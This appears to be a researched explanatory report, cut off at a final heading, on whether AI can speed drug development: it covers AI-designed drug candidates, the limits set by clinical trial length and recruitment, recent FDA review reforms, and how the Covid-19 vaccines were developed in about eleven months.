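*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that doctors randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, but it also had an encouraging result in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the averages substantially, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years.

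Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in its phase III trial of rentosertib a dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial (NCT07687459) will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Its main endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

The other prominent candidate in phase III is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. Generate Biomedicines (2026) used AI to engineer it so that patients would need an injection only twice a year. In phase I, the amount in the body took about 98 days to fall by half. The company is running two identical phase III trials, which count asthma attacks over 52 weeks.

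Companies have already dropped other AI candidates. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this kind had little effect. DSP-1181, another early AI-designed drug, was dropped after phase I even though it looked safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

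So far, AI has most clearly sped up drug discovery. BioSpace reports that 22 of Insilico's projects each took 12 to 18 months to produce a candidate for animal safety studies, compared with the typical two and a half to four years. That saves one to three years before the first human dose.

General-purpose AI models have begun to do some of this work too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how GPT-6.2 designed proteins to attach to five targets, including some involved in cancer and immune diseases. A specialised AI tool worked out the genetic sequences for the designs. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. At that rate, a laboratory can expect to find a binder after making a few dozen proteins. But a protein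 drug has to do more than attach to its target, and nobody has yet given these proteins to a patient.

### Amodei's year

In an interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials will be "much faster" and might take one year. He could have meant a single trial or the whole sequence of phases.

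Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that he had conflated a trial's chance of success with its speed. However good the drug is, it takes time to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, ship refrigerated vials and satisfy regulators. Recent data are consistent with her view. In the year when IQVIA found the 75% success rate, development times across the industry were as long as at any point in the past decade, and Roland sees AI's effect in success rates at small companies but not in overall speed.

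Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as these women do. Results in these rats predict human results unusually well, and 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials, which suggests that a high chance of success is not enough to speed up drug development.

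Teslo blames the use of fractures as the endpoint. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, and many depend on falls as much as on bone strength. A phase III trial therefore enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The case shows that trials can be long even when the success rate is high. It is weaker evidence that long trials drove investors away, because cheap generic osteoporosis drugs also reduce what a new one can earn.

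For broader evidence on investment, Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. About 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on quick surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, Teslo expects investment to go to diseases with fast endpoints and research on conditions such as ageing to lag.

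### When a better drug does shorten a trial

Teslo's distinction is right, but a better drug can be one that is more likely to work or one that has a larger effect. A larger effect does shorten a trial that waits for events such as heart attacks. By the events formula given earlier, a trial of a drug that prevents half of events needs to record about 65, compared with about 630 for a drug that prevents a fifth.

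In the earlier example, where 10,000 patients join evenly over two years, the trial of the weaker drug takes four and a half years. The trial of the stronger drug reaches 65 events after about 16 months, when hospitals have enrolled only 6,600 people. At $53,000 a patient, stopping there would save about $180 million. This is the best case for Amodei's prediction, and 16 months is fairly close to the year he predicted.

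The company does not need to know in advance that the drug is so strong. Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early if a planned check of the data shows an overwhelming benefit, though she does not regard this as a general solution.

Few drugs for common chronic diseases have effects this large. Lovastatin prevented 37% of first coronary events, and the cholesterol trial that changed doctors' minds in 1984 showed a reduction of 19%. A drug's effect is also limited by how much of the disease depends on its target, however completely the drug blocks that target. Amodei's prediction therefore depends more on AI finding better targets than on AI designing better molecules, but most of the programmes in Roland's data use AI to design molecules. Rentosertib is a better test of the prediction because AI found its target.

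A drug that is more likely to work but no stronger still needs 630 events, unless regulators accept weaker proof. Arguably, they could. Suppose that 100 drugs enter phase III and half of them work. Under the usual standard, trials detect 80% of the drugs that work and let 2.5% of useless drugs pass. On average, 40 good drugs and 1.25 useless ones would pass, so 3% of the drugs that pass would be useless. Now suppose that AI raises the number that work to 90, and that regulators let 10% of useless drugs pass. On average, 72 good drugs and one useless one would pass, so only 1.4% of the drugs that pass would be useless. Patients would be better protected from useless drugs, even though each trial would need about 360 events instead of 630.

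However, regulators would have to trust the figure of 90 in 100, and only completed trials can establish it. Teslo also points out that most AI systems for drug development train on laboratory and animal data, which reflect human biology imperfectly. To make near-certain predictions, these systems would need far more data from people, especially from small early trials, so their progress depends on how quickly those trials run.

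### What still takes time

Safety testing limits how small a trial can be, even for a very effective drug. If a disease clears up in 70% of patients on a drug and 12% on placebo, about a dozen patients in each group are enough to show that the drug works. Takeda's application for zasocitinib included data on nearly 3,000 patients. The company also compared the drug with an existing treatment and followed people for up to a year, but it needed so many patients, in large part, because side effects are rarer than benefits.

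The rule that at least 100 people must take a long-term drug for a year need not cause any delay in a large trial. By the end of the 16-month trial, around 800 patients would already have taken the drug for a year. The rule matters most for a drug so effective that a small trial could prove its benefit in weeks.

Recruitment takes longer than treatment in both of the AI candidates' phase III programmes. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for rentosertib's main results, 37 months after the first dose. Each patient takes the drug for 12 months. Recruiting 320 people with a rare disease at 47 Chinese hospitals, about seven per hospital, will take most of the other 25 months. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well.

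Generate Biomedicines has to enrol 786 people in each of its two trials. It enrolled the first person in January 2026 and expects to enrol the last in the first half of 2028. The company says that by August 2026 regulators had authorised the trials in 33 of the 42 countries where it plans to run them. The antibody's design can reduce how often patients need an injection, but it cannot speed up regulators' decisions in the remaining countries.

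Drugs for slow diseases are harder still to test. A trial of an anti-ageing drug might have to follow patients for decades to show that they live longer. A good surrogate endpoint would shorten the wait, and Teslo thinks AI could help to find one by comparing data across trials. But it took 12 years to get bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, which she attributes to companies keeping their data separately, weak funding for something that every company could use, and a slow regulatory process.

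### If success doubled

Suppose AI doubles the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials from 10% to 20%, and trials still take eight years. Of every 100 candidates that enter trials, 20 would reach patients instead of 10, but the successful ones that start in 2027 would still not reach the market until 2035.

For a patient with a particular disease, though, a higher success rate can shorten the wait. Suppose one candidate for the disease enters trials each year, starting now. If each has a 10% chance of success, the first one that works will on average be the tenth to start, and approval will come 17 years from now. At 20%, it will on average be the fifth, and approval will come in 12 years. Doubling the success rate therefore saves five years, while halving the length of the trials from eight years would save four.

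PitchBook expects AI to raise the overall success rate from about 8% to 18%. The table shows what that would mean for 100 candidates. It is based on the midpoints of PitchBook's ranges for the first two phases and on the assumption that 53% of drugs that reach phase III win approval, which reproduces PitchBook's totals.

| | Enter phase I | Enter phase II | Enter phase III | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
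| Ordinary candidates | 100 | 52 | 15 | 8 |
| AI improves phase I only | 100 | 85 | 25 | 13 |
| AI improves phases I and II | 100 | 85 | 34 | 18 |

Half of the gain depends on the phase II advantage, for which the evidence so far is four successes in ten. Any gain would also require more patients. If each drug in phase III needs 2.66 trials of 630 people, the averages that Sertkaya and Berger found, the drugs in the first row would need about 25,000 phase III patients and those in the last row about 57,000. Unless hospitals can find that many, recruitment will slow and each trial will take longer.

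## Regulatory review and the attempts to shorten it

After a successful phase III trial, a company still needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug. In the United States this takes 8 to 12 months if the FDA approves the drug on its first review. FDA leaders launched several reforms in 2025 and 2026 to speed up both the review and the trials before it. The review is a small part of the wait for a new drug. The FDA affects development times much more through its rules on evidence, because companies plan the number, size and length of their trials to meet those rules.

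### What happens to an application

Companies usually meet FDA reviewers at least two months before applying, to agree on what the application must contain. According to the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, which lists the agency's commitments to the companies whose fees help pay for reviews, a complete application includes full reports on the phase III trials and long-term safety. It also lists every hospital that took part in the trials and every factory that will make the drug, so that inspectors can visit them.

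FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and they can refuse to file it. They then have ten months to review a new drug, or six if it has priority because it could be a significant advance in treating a serious condition. The agency aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. If the company sends major new data during the review, reviewers can take another three months.

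Reviewers have to decide whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. The company must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, although the FDA can authorise products on less evidence in emergencies. Such studies are meant to separate the drug's effect from the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation, according to the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Reviewers therefore look at how the company assigned patients to treatments, whether it fixed its analysis in advance, and how many patients it lost track of.

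Reviewing a new drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. That is about a year's work for four people. Reviewers also tend to use all the time they have. Of the 22 standard applications for new drugs that the FDA approved on the first attempt that year, 19 received approval 11.5 to 12 months after submission, at or just before the deadline. A shorter deadline might therefore save some months without changing the work.

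About a quarter of priority applications and a third of standard ones are not approved at the first review. The FDA sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix them and apply again. Eight of the priority applications that the FDA approved in 2025 had been rejected at least once. They took an average of 30 months from submission to approval, including 16 months back with the company. Ryoncil, a cell therapy for children with a dangerous complication of transplants, needed three reviews and almost five years. Its maker, Mesoblast, spent more than three of those years preparing its two resubmissions.

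In Nuijten and van Gelder's breakdown, regulatory review accounts for 1.3 of the 10.5 years between the start of phase I and approval. If the FDA approved every drug on the day the application arrived, more than nine years would remain. Changing the evidence it accepts can save far more time. The FDA approved lovastatin because it lowered cholesterol, eleven years before a trial showed that it reduced heart attacks.

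### Approving a bad drug or delaying a good one

A regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or it can delay or reject one that would have helped. With a given amount of evidence, any rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common.

The American rules took their modern form after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women around 1960, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. Before 1962, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling after a set period unless the FDA objected. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of that year also required the company to prove in controlled studies that the drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

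The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before it and about 16 a year afterwards, and he found little evidence that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs. In the same period, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many medicines reached British patients years before American ones, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". Defenders of the law replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Earlier access also harmed some British patients. In 1970, British doctors began prescribing the heart drug practolol, which the FDA never approved. Its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

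Critics also argue that regulators are too cautious because the harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. A family harmed by a bad drug knows whom to blame, but a patient who dies while a good drug is under review rarely knows that it exists.

How strict approval should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that half of the drugs in phase III work, and that every trial is the size described earlier, so that a working drug's result is on average 2.8 standard errors above zero. Let *R* be the number of times worse it is to approve a useless drug than to reject a good one. The regulator should lower the bar until, among drugs that only just pass, the harm from the useless ones equals the benefit from the good ones. That happens at

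bar = 1.4 + ln(*R*) / 2.8 standard errors

| Which mistake is worse | Best bar | Useless drugs that pass | Good drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a useless drug is 5 times worse | 1.97 | 2.4% | 20% |
| They are equally bad | 1.40 | 8% | 8% |
| Rejecting a good drug is 5 times worse | 0.83 | 20% | 2.4% |

The usual standard, a bar of 1.96, almost exactly matches the top row. That seems reasonable for a mild disease with good treatments already available, but it is much harder to defend for a disease that kills most patients within a year.

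Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made a fuller version of this calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They used data on the burden of different diseases to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake. For pancreatic cancer, the best rule would let through about a quarter of useless drugs, ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it would let through slightly more than 1%, so the usual standard is too lenient.

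The figures depend on how many drugs work, and that number could change if the rule changed. If a useless drug had a one-in-four chance of approval, companies would have good reason to run trials of drugs they expected to fail. Doctors and insurers would then have to work out which approved cancer drugs were worth using. The argument for different standards for different diseases is strong, but a 25% threshold would probably need another safeguard, such as a compulsory trial after approval.

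### Accelerated approval

The FDA has had a version of that arrangement since 1992 called accelerated approval, which relies on a surrogate endpoint until results from a confirmatory trial are available. A single main trial is often enough to get a drug onto the market this way, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Brown and colleagues found a three-year difference for this route, which is more than twice the length of the whole review. Some of that difference may arise because many of the drugs that qualify are cancer drugs whose effects show up quickly.

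Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial in 463 women who had already had a premature baby. Of those who received the injections, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo. Early birth was a surrogate for the outcome that mattered, the baby's health. In the confirmatory trial, which enrolled about 1,700 women and reported in 2019, the drug made no significant difference to early births or to the babies' health.

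FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the company contested this and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. By then women had been taking it for twelve years, including four after its confirmatory trial failed. In late 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made withdrawal quicker. Officials still hesitate to remove a drug that may help some patients, as they did with sotorasib, a lung cancer drug whose confirmatory trial had disappointing results.

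### Vouchers for a two-month review

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company with a voucher could expect a decision one to two months after filing a complete application. Officials awarded vouchers to drugs they judged important to national priorities. By January 2026, 18 treatments had received vouchers, for conditions including cancer, obesity, deafness and infertility, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

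A voucher could save about ten months for a drug that would otherwise get a standard review, and about six for one that would otherwise get priority review. That matters to a dying patient, but it is a small part of the eight or ten years the whole process takes. Reviewing an application takes 7,849 hours, so finishing in two months requires about 23 people working on nothing else.

Critics called the criteria opaque and said that political appointees were choosing the drugs. PBS reported that FDA reviewers working on an obesity pill learned they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told PBS that the agency could not review an application in one or two months in the same detail as usual. Makary answered that "we've got to try new things". Reuters found that the FDA had delayed several of the reviews, which Holly Fernandez Lynch,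 a health policy professor, took as a good sign that staff were willing to stop and check.

The programme now seems to have stalled. In November 2026, BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cited a Reuters report that the FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May and that new applications were not advancing. The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. An FDA spokesperson said the work was continuing and career staff were still meeting their commitments on accelerated reviews. Nine drugs remain in the programme and may return to the ordinary timetable, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

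### One main trial instead of two

The move to a single main trial could have a larger effect, because it changes the trials themselves. In February 2026, the commissioner and Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's biologics centre, announced the new default in a medical journal (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). A company would need one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease or laboratory proof of how the drug works. Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, but companies could not be sure when the FDA would accept it.

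Prasad and Makary acknowledge that the second trial guarded against drugs passing by luck. If companies tested 10,000 substances that do nothing, about 250 would pass one trial and about 6 would pass two. They argue that the second trial matters less now, because companies seldom test substances at random and can measure a drug's effect on the body in other ways.

A second trial also stops some good drugs. In the earlier example, where half of 100 drugs work, 40 good drugs and 1.25 useless ones pass a single trial. A second trial removes about one useless drug and eight good ones, though companies can reduce the loss of good drugs by making each trial larger. These figures account only for chance errors. A second trial in different hospitals can also expose a flaw in the first, although Prasad and Makary point out that two badly designed trials can both mislead.

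They estimate that a main trial costs $30 million to $150 million. The saving in time is less certain, because companies often run the two trials side by side. Generate Biomedicines is doing this with its asthma antibody. Dropping one trial would halve the number of patients it needs, which might shorten recruitment, but it would still follow each patient for 52 weeks. According to AJMC, a medical news publisher, about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the past five years had already won approval on a single study. AJMC expects the change to mostly affect drugs for common diseases.

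Former officials objected more to how the policy came about than to its substance. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the factors in the article were reasonable but wanted far more detail. Peter Pitts, another former official, asked whether anyone besides Prasad and Makary had taken part in the decision. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer work for years, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

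In June 2026, the month after Makary left, the FDA published draft guidance that describes two ways to get approval with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with evidence from earlier phases. The draft is not binding, and the FDA can still ask for a second trial.

### Watching trials as they run

In April 2026 the FDA announced that its scientists had begun to follow two cancer trials as the data came in. AstraZeneca is testing a treatment for mantle cell lymphoma and Amgen one for small-cell lung cancer. In AstraZeneca's trial, software takes data directly from patients' electronic records and sends it to the agency, according to HealthDay (2026). Normally the FDA sees results only after the company has collected them, checked them and written them up, often during a pause between phases. The agency planned a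 larger pilot for the summer.

Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, estimated that the approach could shorten trials by 20% to 40%, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. That looks optimistic, since it would save 1.9 to 3.7 years of a 9.3-year development time. Removing every interval between trials, which Roland puts at 17 months in total, would save less than the low end of that range. Live data also cannot make patients enrol faster or make the events a trial is waiting for happen sooner. Makary justified the pilot by claiming that paperwork and administration take up 45% of the time before submission, but IQVIA's 45% is for "white space", which covers much more.

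The approach could still help where a company would otherwise wait months for the FDA's view on a dose. Like an adaptive trial, it would need firm rules, set in advance, about who may act on early results.

### Starting trials sooner

Before first giving a drug to people, an American company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with animal study results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The FDA has 30 days to review it. In China the review takes 30 working days for eligible innovative drugs, down from 60, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*. In Australia a company only notifies the regulator, which does not review the study data beforehand, and dosing can begin within five to six weeks.

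The American regulator is therefore at least as quick on paper as the Chinese one. Yet phase I trials that can take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). This compares a slow American trial with an ordinary Chinese one, since the median phase I trial in Cho and colleagues' data lasted 7.5 months. Still, companies have been moving trials to China, which overtook the United States in the number of phase I trials in 2021.

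Much of the difference arises before and after the official review. American companies prepare more data than they need for fear that the FDA will put the trial on hold, and some tests that the United States expects before the first dose can wait until phase II elsewhere. After the FDA's 30-day review, each hospital's ethics board may want changes to the protocol, and each hospital negotiates its own contract. Enrolment in China can run two to three times faster, partly because more patients there have not yet had other treatment. Chinese doctors can also start some trials themselves without going through the national drug regulator, as Hilary Marston, a former chief medical officer of the FDA, points out in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*.

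Operation TrialBlazer, which the US health department announced in June 2026, is meant to bring early trials back. One part gives companies clearer instructions so that they submit only the manufacturing data a phase I trial needs, which the FDA expects to save them 6 to 12 months (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026). Another is a pilot that the agency formally launched on 15 September (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). Companies will each work with a hospital or research organisation to prepare the IND and will send it to the FDA in parts, with feedback on each. The agency plans to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and partners by 18 December 2026 (Mondaq, *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*).

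The health department estimates that TrialBlazer as a whole could halve the time American trials take, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*. Saving 6 to 12 months at the start is believable, but halving the total would also require recruiting and following phase III patients much faster. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told BioSpace that hospitals, rather than the agency, are the main cause of delay even in early trials. Dave Penake, who runs a small drug company, thinks that using one ethics board for all of a trial's hospitals could save another 6 to 12 months. The FDA proposed such a rule in 2022 and is considering it again. Hospitals may resist because their boards dislike giving up oversight of their own patients.

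### Staff losses and political pressure

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, after 13 months. A federal health official attributed his departure to a dispute over fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, which the White House had pressed him to authorise, according to KIOS's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026). The White House then nominated Heidi Overton but withdrew her name in November when Republican senators' support wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton* (2026). On 1 December, Sara Brenner, an adviser to health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., became the latest choice for acting commissioner, according to Scripps News' *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

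Companies plan trials years ahead, so erratic decisions can delay them more than a slow review. Makary's FDA promised to ask for fewer trials while asking some companies for more. Early in 2026 it refused to accept Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, objecting to the treatment given to the control group, and reversed that decision within days. It also removed long-standing warnings from some hormone treatments without consulting an advisory committee. Makary defended this by calling such committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". More recently, the agency appears to have stopped publishing its rejection letters, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. Without these letters, it is harder for other companies to learn what reviewers want.

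The FDA's drug centre has lost nearly 20% of its staff to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations, according to Newsday. Makary said that consolidating the agency's systems would save at least $120 million a year and help pay for rehiring up to 3,000 scientists, while AI tools took over some of the paperwork. At the drug review programme's average cost of about $236,000 per employee, $120 million would pay for roughly 500 people.

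So far the losses have not clearly slowed reviews. The FDA met all ten of its review deadline targets for applications received in the 2024 fiscal year, and as of September 2025 it was meeting eight of the ten for the 2025 fiscal year. Those targets measure how quickly reviewers answer, and a wrong approval can take years to come to light, as Makena's did.

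## The Covid-19 vaccines: running the stages at the same time

Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. In 2020, the American company Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, each went from the genome of a new virus to an authorised vaccine in about eleven months. Both still ran small safety trials and then a large trial against a placebo. They saved time mostly by starting each step before the previous one had finished, a risk that companies can rarely afford.

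Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow the instructions to make the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to attack that protein.

### 343 days

Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 10 January 2020. Researchers designed the spike for Moderna's vaccine within 24 hours, and Moderna began making doses for human trials within five days, according to Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* dates the vaccine's final sequence to 13 January, so the design took one to three days.

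| | Moderna | Pfizer–BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Genome released | 10 January | 10 January |
| First human dose | 16 March (day 66) | 23 April (day 104) |
| Phase III starts | 27 July (day 199) | 27 July (day 199) |
| First efficacy result | 16 November (day 311) | 9 November (day 304) |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December (day 343) | 11 December (day 336) |

People often quote a shorter time. *Pandemic preparedness and response* gives 326 days from genome to first approval, which matches a count from 11 January to 2 December, when Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine.

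For Moderna, 277 of the 343 days came after the first human dose. A computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most three days.

### The work done before 2020

The design was quick because researchers already knew what to make. The spike changes shape as it fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the shape from before the change. Scientists learned this from the respiratory virus RSV, after a vaccine against it failed in 1966. They then found two small changes that hold the spike of MERS, a related coronavirus, in its earlier shape. Corbett and her colleagues had already protected mice from a lethal dose of MERS with an mRNA vaccine based on this altered spike. In January 2020, they made the same two changes to the new virus's spike.

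The mRNA technology also had a long history. Researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman made mRNA that did not set off a violent immune reaction. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, began in 2013. The Covid-19 vaccines arrived 27 years after the mouse study.

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, estimate that the US government spent $337 million on this earlier work between 1985 and 2019, about 1% of the $31.9 billion it had spent on the mRNA vaccines by March 2022. The estimate is low because it excludes $5.9 billion in less closely related grants and all spending by other countries.

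Using mRNA also shortened manufacturing. Making the cell lines and purified protein for a conventional protein vaccine usually takes more than a year, while a factory can make mRNA in weeks.

### Overlapping trials

Every company that had reached phase III by January 2021 started it before finishing phase I, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a study by the US Congress's auditors. Each company first checked safety and antibody levels in a small group, then began the next trial while it continued to follow that group. One company told the auditors that it would normally spend six months reviewing phase II data before starting phase III, but this time it took three weeks.

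Companies also ran some animal studies alongside the human trials, or relied on safety studies of older vaccines made with the same technology. One company had more than ten such studies.

Recruitment was very fast. Pfizer enrolled 43,548 people at 152 sites between 27 July and 14 November, or about 18 a week at each site. In the earlier phase III example, each hospital enrolled one patient every six weeks. Pfizer needed people without the disease, who are much more numerous than patients with a particular illness, and many were eager to join.

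One company said the hurry left it no time to look for the smallest dose that worked, and that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed. When vaccine is scarce, larger doses mean fewer people can be vaccinated. Moderna's original dose contained 100 micrograms of mRNA, and the company later used half as much for boosters.

### Who paid for the gamble

A company normally waits for proof that a vaccine works before it builds the capacity to make hundreds of millions of doses, because it would lose that investment if the vaccine failed. Building first is called manufacturing at risk, and in 2020 governments took on much of the financial risk.

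In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion and was backing six vaccines that used three different technologies. If each vaccine had a 30% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would work was 88%. Vaccines that share a technology can fail for the same reason, so officials backed more than one technology. The FDA authorised three of the six by the end of February 2021 and a fourth in 2022. It never authorised the other two.

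Moderna received about $1.7 billion for its clinical trials, and would have kept it if the vaccine had failed. Pfizer paid for its own trials but was promised $2 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* describes this arrangement as similar to an advance market commitment. A purchase promise assures the company of a buyer, but the company still bears the loss if the product doesn't work.

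*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of developing and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion in 2020 and 2021, including $42.7 billion in advance purchases. It estimates that the vaccines avoided $786 billion in medical costs and lost work, about ten times the cost, without counting the value of the lives saved. The true cost was higher, because the total excludes research from before 2020 and assumes a delivery cost of $3.70 per person based on poorer countries, but it would have to be many times higher to exceed the estimated savings.

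Some manufacturing delays remained despite the funding. Staff at one factory told the congressional auditors that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Companies had released 63.7 million doses to the US government by the end of January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million.

### 170 cases

Pfizer's trial, like the heart trials described earlier, had to wait for people to fall ill. Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, 170 developed Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose. Of these, 8 had received the vaccine and 162 the placebo, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases.

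By the events formula, a trial needs only a handful of cases to show that such an effective vaccine works better than a placebo. Pfizer planned for about 160 cases because it assumed its vaccine would be less effective and had to show that it prevented well over 30% of cases.

The cases came quickly because the virus was spreading widely. People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7% a year, and the trial collected its 170 cases in an average of 46 days of follow-up per person. At a tenth of the infection rate, a trial of the same size would have needed about 15 months of follow-up to collect as many.

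Safety follow-up could not go faster. The FDA required a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose, which was given three weeks after the first. For a full licence, companies typically provide at least six months. Two months was long enough to catch most side effects, which usually appear within six weeks of vaccination, but the trial was too small to catch very rare ones. Severe allergic reactions followed about 11 in every million Pfizer doses. The trial had about 19,000 vaccinated people in its main safety group, so it could rule out only reactions that affected more than about one person in 6,000, however long those people were followed.

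Regulators also worked in parallel. In a rolling review, a company submits each part of its application as it is ready. British regulators reviewed the Pfizer vaccine this way. The FDA advised on trial design and examined results as they became available. It authorised the vaccine for emergency use three weeks after Pfizer's request and one day after its advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). An ordinary review takes most of a year. The FDA gave full approval in August 2021.

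### Should volunteers have been infected on purpose?

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, rather than waiting for them to catch the disease. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing Covid-19 vaccines this way on about 100 healthy young adults. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part through the campaign group 1Day Sooner.

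Supporters pointed out that the risk was small and that the volunteers understood it. Covid-19 killed roughly one in 10,000 infected people in their mid-twenties, so there was about a 1% chance that someone in a group of 100 would die. People are allowed to donate a kidney, which is riskier. The vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year, so having them a month earlier could have saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

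Opponents replied that there was no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. Results in healthy 25-year-olds might not apply to 80-year-olds, who most needed protection. Regulators would still want safety data from thousands of people. A death in the trial could also have damaged public trust in vaccines.

Britain funded a programme of challenge trials in October 2020, but researchers did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021, three months after vaccination had begun. They had to make a suitable batch of virus and find the right dose. They gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated young adults, about half of whom became infected, and none became seriously ill. If the work had begun in March 2020 and taken as long, researchers would still have been looking for the right dose when phase III started. The ethical case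 for the trials was strong, but for Covid-19 they would probably have saved little time unless someone had prepared the virus in advance. They would be more useful for a disease that spreads too slowly for an ordinary trial.

### From authorisation to arms
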